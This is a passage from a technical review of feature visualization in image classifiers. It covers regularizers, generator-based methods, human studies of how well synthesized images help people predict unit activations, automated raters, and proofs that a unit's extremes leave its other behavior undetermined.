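For the two-pixel unit, let $x_1 = 2u + v$ and $x_2 = 2u - v$, so that $u$ controls the brightness the pixels share and $v$ the difference between them. The activation becomes $14u - v$. A step of 0.1 raises $u$ by 1.4 and lowers $v$ by 0.1, so the pixels rise by nearly the same amount, 2.7 and 2.9. An ordinary step would have raised them by 0.3 and 0.4. Neighboring pixels now change together, so the picture develops broad shapes and smooth color.

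The new coordinates don't move the peaks of the activation, but they can change which peak the loop reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the technique acts as a regularizer or only speeds up the search. It seemed to reduce the noise even with all other regularizers off.

Researchers usually combine several regularizers and choose the settings by eye. Yosinski and colleagues reviewed images from 300 random combinations of settings and kept four combinations. For the "gorilla" unit, one combination gave smooth, coarse shapes, another gave fine texture, and others left only sparse outlines. The unit was the same each time, so these differences came from the regularizers.

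This supports an objection by Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*. Unregularized images are usually meaningless to people, so regularization has to make them readable. Offert calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" because it shapes the image before anyone looks at it. He recommends showing many images rather than one.

Offert is right that no single picture represents a unit neutrally, but a researcher can still hold the regularizer constant and compare units. If one unit's image shows fur and another's shows wheels under identical settings and from the same starting image, the difference must come from the network. This control is harder to apply across architectures because, as Nguyen and colleagues warn in their survey, different networks often need different settings to produce their best images.

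### Learned image generators

The strongest regularizers are themselves neural networks. Nguyen and several co-authors introduced one in 2016, which Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey. They trained a generator $G$ to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its training examples were ImageNet photographs paired with CaffeNet's activations for them in a late layer, and the generator had to redraw each photograph from those activations. An additional loss pushed its output to look realistic. The loop then changes the code $h$ instead of the pixels:

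$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - R(h)\big)$$

The search is now much smaller than a search over pixels, since a color image for CaffeNet has 227 by 227 pixels with three values each, or 154,587 numbers. It is also limited to images the generator can produce. The results have natural colors and often show one complete object, whereas earlier methods, for example, scattered pieces of a bell pepper across the picture.

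The drawback is that a realistic detail may come from the generator and not from the unit. Nguyen and his co-authors tested this by training CaffeNet on photographs with switched color channels. The images generated for that network also had switched colors, so the generator had not simply imposed the colors of ordinary photographs. The test doesn't show whether the generator completes shapes that the unit doesn't respond to.

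An image from a generator can also suggest a test. Nguyen and his co-authors searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. This suggested that a branch could be enough to produce the caption. They confirmed it by erasing the bird from a real photograph, after which the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

Offert discusses a case without such a check. Gabriel Goh used the generator method to produce the images that a Yahoo pornography-detection network rated *least* pornographic. The images showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that the training data had probably included landscapes as examples of harmless pictures. Yahoo had not published the data, so the scenery may also have come partly from the generator.

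### Maximizing a score or a probability

For a class, the loop can raise either the score or the softmax probability. As the first section explained, the probability of "cat" also rises when the scores for other classes fall. The gradient shows how much each score matters:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

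If the probabilities are 67 percent for cat, 24 for dog and 9 for ship, the gradient of the cat score gets a weight of about 0.22, and the gradients of the dog and ship scores get about −0.16 and −0.06. Lowering the dog and ship scores together therefore counts as much as raising the cat score.

The factor $P_c$ in front can also make the gradient tiny at the start, because with 1,000 classes a noise image may give "cat" a probability of only about 0.001. The logarithm of the probability has the same gradient without this factor. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggests that maximizing the probability gave poor images because it is hard to optimize, not because it involves the other classes. In their experience, the logarithm works well. Olah and colleagues, however, tried an equivalent calculation and found it no better than maximizing the probability directly. They got better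 images from the class score, though they expect probabilities to work with a strong generator.

An image that scores high for one class can also score high for similar classes. Maximizing the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is also likely to produce a high score for "impala", another antelope, because the animals look alike. Maximizing the score is useful for seeing everything that raises it, including horns and brown fur, but maximizing the logarithm of the probability is better for seeing what distinguishes hartebeests from impalas.

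### Saliency maps, photographs and activation matching

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between local and global explanations. A saliency map is local because it concerns a single photograph, while activation maximization is global because it describes a unit without reference to any one input. For example, the feature visualization of an ear detector doesn't show whether the detector contributed to the label of a given dog. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) therefore combines the two kinds of method, pairing pictures of what the units detect with estimates of how much each contributed to an output.

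A simpler way to study a unit is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate it most strongly. Photographs are always realistic, and a dataset also contains examples of moderate activation, which a search for the maximum leaves out. *DORA* describes a "Siberian husky" unit that activated most strongly on a picture of a dogsled team and also activated strongly on snowy backgrounds. A photograph of dogs in snow can't show by itself whether the dogs or the snow activated the unit.

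The photographs that activate a unit most strongly can also miss some of what it responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine strongest photographs suggested that it detected dog faces. The channel also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of their webcam. None of the nine photographs contained flowers, but the synthesized images partly showed them. Experiments such as those in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) test which kind of image better helps people predict a unit's activation.

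Activation matching, also known as inversion, has a different goal. It looks for an input that reproduces a given list of activations, usually those of a whole layer for a real photograph $x_0$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \big(\lVert A(x) - A(x_0)\rVert^2 + R(x)\big)$$

$A(x)$ is the list of activations, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. The same loop now reduces this distance. For the unit with weights 3 and 4, many inputs give an activation of 3, including (1, 0) and (0, 0.75). If a second unit has weights 4 and −3 and must have an activation of 4, only (1, 0) matches both activations.

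According to Qin and colleagues, inversion shows which information about the photograph the layer has preserved. It does not show what the layer's units respond to most. Because the target is a list of numbers, the method also suits a capsule's output. Qin and colleagues distinguish both methods from DeconvNet, which projects activations back through a reversed network to highlight patterns in an existing image.

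### From 2009 to current variants

The idea of a preferred input comes from neuroscience. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat in the 1950s while recording from its visual cortex. They found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. They had to try many pictures to find the right one, whereas researchers studying an artificial network can use its gradient to change the picture at each step so that the unit responds more strongly.

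Erhan and colleagues first applied the loop in 2009 to two kinds of network trained without labels. They described it as suitable for any network with a computable gradient, a condition that transformers and capsule networks meet. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of CNNs in 2013. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi added total variation, and Google's DeepDream team added jitter.

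Yosinski and colleagues published images for every filter in the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet-like network that year. They also released software that displays activations live from a webcam, so a user can check whether a unit responds to what its image suggests. One channel responded to the faces of humans, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no face class. They wrote that people could guess a class from its images in nearly every case, but this was their impression, not a test result.

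In 2017, Olah and colleagues combined Fourier parametrization with random shifts, rotations and scaling, and published images for every channel of GoogLeNet. The plain loop is still used. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) apply it to two older CNNs, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and again find that the images differ greatly from real ones.

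Recent variants often visualize features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated sets of four images for 100 such features, without knowing which method had made each set. A new method, EnergyDPS, scored higher than MACO and DiffExplainer for how clearly the images in a set shared a meaning. This was a small pilot study, and a clear set can still give a wrong idea of what the feature responds to.

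## What the images help people to predict

Later checks have confirmed some of the ideas about networks that researchers got from feature visualizations. Two examples from the previous section are that a captioning network associated branches with birds and that a GoogLeNet unit responded mainly to fur.

In both cases, the images led researchers to expect a particular response to a photograph, and tests with photographs confirmed it. A few successes don't show how often such predictions are right, and researchers are less likely to publish failed ones. Several groups have therefore asked people to make many predictions about units, and picked most of those units at random.

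### Recognition and prediction

These experiments test an explanation by asking whether a person who has seen it can predict what the unit will do on a new image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, turns this into a number called explanation utility:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The second term is there because people often guess correctly without any explanation. If they get 80 percent of answers right with an explanation and 75 percent without it, the explanation has added only 5 percentage points.

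Recognizing an object in a feature visualization is easier than predicting what the unit will respond to. Someone who sees a dog's head in the image may still not know whether the unit would respond to a dog seen from behind, a cat's face or a fur coat.

Some studies measure only whether the pictures make sense to people. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at pictures for each feature and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether it was interpretable. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces a computed "clarity" score for how easily a person can see the common theme in a set of examples. People can still have the wrong idea of a unit that scores high on either measure, because neither one tests their predictions.

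### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such prediction test for units inside a CNN, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the standard version, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and picks the one that activates the channel more. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

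The 18 reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or images synthesized by the method of Olah and colleagues. A control condition had no reference images. The first experiment covered 45 channels and had ten participants, all familiar with CNNs. The participants chose correctly in 92 percent of trials with photographs, 82 percent with synthesized images, and close to 50 percent without references. On the trials they got right, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

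The synthesized images therefore do improve people's predictions, by roughly 30 points. But the photographs helped more, which surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a simple baseline.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied how many images people saw. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 72 percent for synthesized images and 91 percent for photographs. With only one strongly activating image, it was about 65 percent for a synthesized image and 73 percent for a photograph. Publications often print one synthesized image per unit, so the 65 percent figure is probably a better guide to what their readers learn.

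Hand-picked examples don't seem to be the main problem. In the first experiment, nine of the 45 channels were selected because their images looked easy to interpret. Accuracy on these was only slightly higher than on the random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A defender of feature visualization could object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so the test should use them. This is a good answer for anyone choosing an explanation to use in practice, but it leaves open whether participants understood the channel or just matched similar-looking pictures.

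A later control experiment shows that people can answer some trials correctly without knowing what activates a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These provide almost no information about what activates the unit, yet participants chose correctly in 60.0 percent of trials for ResNet-50, a CNN, and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could rule out the test image that resembled the weakly activating photographs.

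Elimination makes the raw percentages overstate what people learned about the units, but it can't explain the whole advantage of photographs over synthesized images. Participants also did better with photographs when they saw one strongly activating image and no weak ones.

### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization expect synthesized images to be more informative than photographs because a synthesized image should contain only what causes a unit to activate. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so it is hard to tell which of them activates the unit.

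Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If the channel responds to eyes, for example, a person who knows this should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

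Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions, and each worker did 18 main trials. The two lead researchers also did every trial to estimate the best performance that could be expected.

| Reference images | Online workers correct | Lead researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthesized | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
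| None | 60% | 62% |

All four kinds of reference image helped significantly, but they added only 6 to 8 percentage points for the online workers. Synthesized images had no significant advantage over photographs. The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for synthesized images instead of 67, a difference too small to affect the result.

People reached 60 percent accuracy without references because some positions are better guesses than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible gives 63 percent, as does choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Neither rule uses any information about the unit, yet people who saw the synthesized images did only 4 or 5 points better.

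The same kind of image had added about 30 points in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that the two test photographs in that experiment showed different scenes, so a participant who recognized the general subject of the references could often choose correctly. Here, both copies come from the same photograph, so the participant has to know which part of the scene affects the unit.

The task may also partly explain the low scores, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what the unit responds to, or may cover other things as well. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies had very different activations, and it varied greatly from unit to unit. One unit, apparently for a yellow and black pattern, was fairly easy, while for most units people did little better than chance. The images may therefore explain a minority of units well, even though the average score is low.

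### Larger models and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the 2014 network for which Olah and colleagues had developed their method. Newer networks might have clearer units, since a larger network has more units to divide its features among. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using nine models, 767 units and more than 1,900 online workers. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

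Participants again chose between two photographs. With photographs as references, they were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, and they did no better on any newer model than on GoogLeNet. They did slightly worse on two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Synthesized images helped less than photographs for every model on which the researchers compared the two.

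Because different networks need different settings, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the variety term for each model so that the images activated their units to a comparable degree. Synthesized images helped people significantly more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input than with an ordinary ResNet-50. Photographs still helped far more than synthesized images, even with the specially trained network.

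The researchers also made the task harder for two of the models. In the easy version, the test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. In the next version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to 50 percent when they were synthesized images.

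This drop is the most damaging result for feature visualization as an explanation of everyday behavior. A classifier in use rarely receives the photographs that activate a unit most strongly in a huge collection. If synthesized images help only with those, they reveal little about the unit's part in ordinary decisions. The researchers considered whether photographs that produced slightly weaker activations might do so for a separate reason, which would have made the harder task unfair. They found no sign of this, because the activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak.

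These results are for models current in the early 2020s. Larger vision models have since appeared, and results from 2023 can't establish how interpretable their units are.

### Single neurons or combinations

Poor predictions may come from the choice of unit as well as the images. If a neuron responds to several unrelated patterns, a small set of pictures will not make its responses easy to predict. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared single neurons with combinations of neurons, called dictionary elements. A program finds these combinations by looking for patterns that recur across a layer's activations.

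In three experiments, 481 people saw photographs that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary element and picked the new photograph that shared the same pattern. They did better with dictionary elements than with neurons in two CNNs, ResNet-50 and VGG16, especially in the deeper layers. ResNet-50 appeared more interpretable than VGG16 only when people judged dictionary elements.

The earlier scores for single units may therefore underestimate what a person can understand about a network. The finding that people did worse with synthesized images than with photographs is still a fair comparison, because both were tested on the same channels.

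*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tests features found by sparse autoencoders, each of which is a combination of units. Participants see a single new photograph, so they can't answer by ruling out another, and click where they think the feature is active. The researchers score each click against a computed heatmap of the feature's activity. A click on an area of average activity scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers.

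ViT-B, a standard transformer trained on labeled images, scored 86. Four models with more general training (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) scored between 71 and 80. People did better on models whose features were active in small, distinct areas, but six models is a small sample for establishing this pattern.

Colin and colleagues also asked people to describe features in words and rate their confidence in the descriptions. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for locating features. This supports the distinction between recognition and prediction, since it suggests that people can feel they understand a feature without being able to find it in a new picture.

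However, the scores don't show how much the synthesized images helped, because participants saw one alongside nine strongly activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. The task also concerns where a feature is active, whereas participants in the earlier tests judged which image activates a unit more.

### Automated raters

Human tests are slow and expensive. In a small user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants named the concept behind a feature and then predicted its activity in different parts of new images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features, one for bare tree branches and one for water. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with their method would cost about $25,000.

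Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity adjusted to match human judgments, and works in three steps:

1. Calculate how similar each test photograph is, on average, to the strongly activating references and to the weakly activating ones.
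2. Subtract the second similarity from the first for each test photograph.
3. Convert the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly.

Suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.30. The other photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, a difference of −0.05. The correct photograph's difference is higher by 0.35, and a larger gap would give it a higher probability. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 such trials.

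The scores agree well with human results (the correlation is 0.80 for individual units). The researchers also tested the program on units that people had not yet rated. They gave 236 new participants the units with the highest and lowest scores in two CNNs. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, as the program had predicted.

They then applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest for interpretability, and models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower. This extends the 2023 result to many more networks. However, the main analysis uses photographs as references, so it mostly provides evidence about units rather than activation maximization.

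The program also reveals a weakness in the task, which it copies from the human experiment. It only compares how pictures look, yet its scores track those of people. Even an untrained network scores above chance, apparently because many of its random units respond to color. Choosing correctly between two very different photographs may therefore require little more than noticing a resemblance.

Automated raters for language models also score explanations by prediction, but the explanations are sentences instead of synthesized images. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a language model writes a description of a feature from examples of its activations, and a prediction task then measures how good the description is. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a version that used GPT-4, and a 2024 system from the research group EleutherAI cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

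### What an expert might learn

All these experiments may underestimate how useful feature visualization is, because a researcher who studies a network for months could learn more from the images than an online worker does in a few minutes.

Lack of training doesn't seem to explain the results. The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues included ten people who knew CNNs and 13 who didn't, and found no significant difference between the two groups. A study of 23 people could miss a modest difference, but in the occlusion study even the lead researchers, who had designed the task and knew the method well, reached only 69 percent with synthesized images.

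Borowski and colleagues set no time limit, so time pressure isn't a good explanation either. They also told participants the correct answer after every trial. Four participants reported that their first impression of the synthesized images was more reliable than further thought, and a few found the images exhausting.

The objection is stronger when applied to what experts do besides looking at images. A researcher can erase a bird from a photograph, try a new input or read the weights that connect one unit to another. The participants could do none of this. They only answered questions about images that someone else had chosen, so the experiments don't measure how useful a feature visualization is as the starting point for an investigation.

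*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a measure called debugging utility. It is the probability that people fix an error in a model when they have an explanation, minus the probability that they fix it without one. To apply this to synthesized images, researchers could give two groups of experts the same faulty network, the same photographs and the same amount of time, and let both test their own inputs. Only one group would also get the synthesized images.

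The mixed condition in the occlusion study is the closest that any experiment with people described here comes to testing whether synthesized images add anything to photographs. Online workers scored 67 percent both with the mixture and with photographs alone, while the two researchers scored 68 percent with the mixture and 73 percent with photographs alone. The total was always nine images, so the mixture had four fewer photographs. The study therefore found no benefit from replacing some photographs with synthesized images, but it did not test whether an expert would gain from having a full set of each.

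## What a unit's maximum leaves undetermined

Synthesized images helped participants little when the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. The images' strange look may partly explain this, but there is also a mathematical reason. A feature visualization approximates the input at which a unit's activation peaks, and knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) develop this point into a set of proofs in *Don't trust your eyes* and also check whether an ordinary CNN processes feature visualizations in the same way as photographs.

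### Two units with the same extremes

Suppose a unit has one input, $x$, ranging from 0 to 1. If its activation equals $x$, the activation is lowest, 0, at $x = 0$ and highest, 1, at $x = 1$. A unit whose activation is $x^{20}$ has the same extremes. But at $x = 0.9$, the first unit's activation is 0.90 and the second's is 0.12. The second unit is far more selective, since its activation stays close to 0 until the input almost matches the preferred one. Even with perfect pictures of both extremes, a person couldn't tell which of these units they were looking at.

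Geirhos and colleagues treat understanding a unit as being able to predict its activation $f(x)$ for a new input $x$. They distinguish three grades of understanding:

1. predicting $f(x)$ exactly
2. predicting $f(x)$ to within a chosen error
3. predicting only whether $f(x)$ is closer to the unit's maximum or to its minimum

A person who knows only the extremes can't reliably do any of these for the input 0.9. One unit's activation, 0.90, is closer to the maximum and the other's, 0.12, is closer to the minimum, so even the easiest question has a different answer for each unit. Guessing the midpoint, 0.51, would be wrong by 0.39 for either unit.

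### What the proofs rule out

The proofs cover inputs with any number of values, each between 0 and 1, such as the pixels of an image, and activations scaled to the same range. They assume that a person knows a unit's lowest and highest activations and the inputs that produce them. This is more than people usually know in practice, because activation maximization only approximates the maximum and many publications show no minimum. A decoder is any rule, whether a formula or a person's intuition, that uses this information to predict the unit's activation for every input.

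Proposition 1 describes what a decoder can always achieve. It can predict the midpoint of the activation range for every input, and its error will never exceed half the range:

$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\min} + f_{\max}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

If a unit's activations run from 0 to 1, a constant guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. This guess uses the lowest and highest activations but ignores both images. The images therefore improve this guarantee only if using them brings the maximum error below 0.5.

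According to Theorem 1, they don't. For any decoder and any unit in several broad classes, there is a unit in the same class with the same extremes for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The proof needs only two functions. With the minimum at 0 and the maximum at 1, they are:

- $f_1$, which stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 1
- $f_2$, which rises in a straight line to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and then stays there

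At $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1. Whatever a decoder predicts for that input, it must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Because of the flat stretches, several inputs share the extreme values. A very slight slope would remove these ties and hardly change the gap.)

Theorem 2 extends the result to the easiest grade, which asks only whether a function's value is closer to its maximum or its minimum. At $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is at its minimum and $f_2$ is at its maximum, so either answer is wrong for one of them.

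Both functions consist of straight pieces, and a large enough ReLU network can compute any such function exactly, so knowing that a unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help determine which function it computes. Knowing that the network fits its training data as well as possible doesn't help either, because each function is the best possible fit for some set of data.

Geirhos and colleagues go through a series of stronger assumptions about the unit to find out when its extremes are enough:

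| What the person knows about the unit | Exact value? | Within a chosen error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No | No |
| The network fits some set of data as well as possible | No | No | No |
| Its steepness stays below a known limit (Lipschitz) | No | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
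| It only rises or only falls as the inputs increase (monotonic) | No | No | No |
| It never rises above a straight line between two of its points (convex) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant (affine), with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that for nearly every unit in the class, there is another with the same extremes that the decoder gets wrong. For affine units with several inputs, this is true only for some positions of the extremes. Some predictions about a unit in a "No" class can still be right. "Yes" is a much stronger claim, because it means a single decoder gives the correct activation for every unit in the class and every input.

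A limit on steepness helps because it prevents the activation from changing much between nearby inputs. Suppose a unit's activation goes from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and can never change more than 1.2 times as fast as $x$. At $x = 0.5$, the activation must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A person could tell whether the activation is closer to 0 or 1 for every input except those between about 0.42 and 0.58. With a limit of 2 or more, the activation at $x = 0.5$ could again be anything from 0 to 1.

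Convexity rules out $f_2$, which rises above the straight line between its extremes. For convex units, Geirhos and colleagues prove only that the error can reach a quarter of the range. Convexity may reduce the error less than this result implies, because $x$ and $x^{20}$ are both convex, and any prediction for the input 0.9 is off by at least 0.39 for one of them.

### How the limit on the input matters

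Even weighted sums, the simplest units in a network, can share a minimum and a maximum but respond differently to other inputs. For example, two units might take inputs $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, with one computing $0.9a + 0.1b$ and the other $0.1a + 0.9b$. Both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but for the input (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

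The published proof uses a different case, with the minimum at (0, 1) and the maximum at (1, 0). It also includes a remark that a minimum at (0, 0) always lets a person recover the whole function. The two sums above show that this is wrong when the maximum is at (1, 1). The error doesn't affect the theorem, and correcting it adds another case in which the extremes don't determine the function.

When each pixel has its own upper and lower limit, the image that maximizes a weighted sum makes every pixel with a positive weight as bright as possible and every pixel with a negative weight as dark as possible. The image therefore shows the sign of each weight but not its size.

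If the limit is instead on the length of the whole image, the best image is proportional to the weights, as in the two-pixel example of the activation maximization loop. Under a length limit of 1, $0.9a + 0.1b$ peaks at about (0.99, 0.11) and $0.1a + 0.9b$ at about (0.11, 0.99), so their visualizations clearly differ. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this exception and note that a regularizer could make affine units predictable from their extremes.

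Even when the input's length is limited, a person must know that a unit is a weighted sum to work out the rest of its behavior from its peak. Suppose the inputs $a$ and $b$ can be negative, the input's length is at most 1, and $u = 0.6a + 0.8b$. A unit that computes $u$ and one that computes $u^3$ both have a maximum of 1 at (0.6, 0.8) and a minimum of −1 at the opposite point. For the input (1, 0), however, the activation is 0.6 for $u$ but only about 0.22 for $u^3$. Units deep inside a CNN are rarely plain weighted sums of the pixels, so a person can't work out the rest of their behavior from the peak, even with a length limit.

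### How a CNN processes the images

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations show unrelated pictures while its accuracy barely changes. Most networks have not been altered this way, so this result is weak evidence of how trustworthy the images usually are. The researchers therefore separately tested an unmodified Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet).

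If a feature visualization for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat, including units in earlier layers that respond to paws or fur. If it raises the "cat" score by activating quite different units, it doesn't explain how the network processes real cats.

The check compares two images by their activations in one layer, using Spearman's rank correlation. This method replaces each activation with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree. If three neurons have activations of 1, 5 and 2 for one image and 10, 90 and 30 for another, their order is the same and the correlation is 1. The correlation is −1 if the order is reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

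A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even photographs of a cat and an airplane may activate some of the same units. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use two reference levels. Pairs of photographs from the same class set the upper level, and pairs from different classes set the lower one. If the average correlations for these pairs are $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{different}}$, and the average between visualizations and photographs of the same class is $s_{\text{vis}}$, the score is

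$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Suppose the correlations in a layer are 0.30 for photographs of the same class, 0.20 for photographs of different classes and 0.21 for visualizations, so the score is 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another.

The researchers picked ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten visualizations for each using Olah and colleagues' method, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. They compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because comparing photographs from all 1,000 classes in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years.

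The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualization of "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of flowers, airplanes or pizza were. The score rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, two other measures of agreement, gave the same result.

Low scores in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, since a useful picture of a cat can have unusual edges and colors. Low scores in the middle layers are more serious because Olah and colleagues describe units there as responding to parts of objects. The higher scores near the end are weaker evidence for the images than they may seem, because the loop works directly on a unit in the last layer, and Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activations there can result from different processing earlier on.

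An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored low only because they differ from the network's training images. The researchers tested this by taking the reference photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are roughly 10 to 15 percent less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that don't belong to any ImageNet class. If difference from the training images were enough to explain the low scores, photographs from these datasets should also have had little in common with others of their own class. They remained much more similar to one another than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. This degree of difference therefore can't explain the low scores, but visualizations may differ from the training images far more than any photograph in NINCO does.

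### Why a passing score would not be enough

A method that fails the check doesn't show how the network normally processes images, but a method that passes can still mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate the same units as the photographs and pass easily, but a person looking at it would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

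Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass the check automatically, since the network processes them like other photographs, but they leave the same doubt about the cow and the grass. The mathematical argument also applies to them, because two functions can have the same five or ten highest peaks and behave very differently between those peaks. Several varied images of a unit's preferred inputs therefore give a person more information, but they don't guarantee how the unit responds to other inputs.

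### Whether the results apply in practice

The proofs concern the worst case, establishing that a misleading counterpart to a unit exists but not that training ever produces one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so there is no obvious reason why training would avoid them. They leave open how often such functions occur in trained networks, because answering that would require a much better theory of training. Feature visualizations may therefore usually give people the right idea of what a unit does, although nothing guarantees it.

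The proofs also count errors on every possible input, including noise and gray blends of two pictures, but the problem remains for someone who cares only about photographs. If nothing else is known about a network, two versions of a unit with the same extremes can differ on almost any image, including an ordinary photograph.

Synthesized images helped people in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with Theorem 2, because a person's expectations can happen to suit a particular unit. The participants also had an easier task than the one in the theorem, since they chose between photographs from opposite ends of the activation range. A person who succeeds on some units still can't predict which others will fit their expectations.

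If the theory is relevant to trained networks, people should find simpler units easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on 84 Inception-V1 units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people could predict activations. For each unit, they started the loop from the 20 photographs that activated it most strongly and measured the angle by which the gradient turned from one step to the next. The gradient of a weighted sum would not turn at all. Units with smaller angles over the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. A second measure, the distance of the loop's path from a straight line, showed no relation to interpretability (correlation 0.02). This is weak support for the theory, and the researchers call it preliminary.

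The processing check has a narrower scope than the proofs. It covers only last-layer units in one network from 2014. Geirhos and colleagues chose these units because each has a known class, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. Researchers need feature visualizations most for hidden units, which have no labels. The check could be adapted to hidden units by using each unit's most strongly activating photographs in place of a class, but the results for class units don't show what it would find. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which introduces an alternative method, applies a version of the check with Pearson correlation and also finds that conventional visualizations aren't processed along the same path as photographs. This adds some independent support, though again only for class units.

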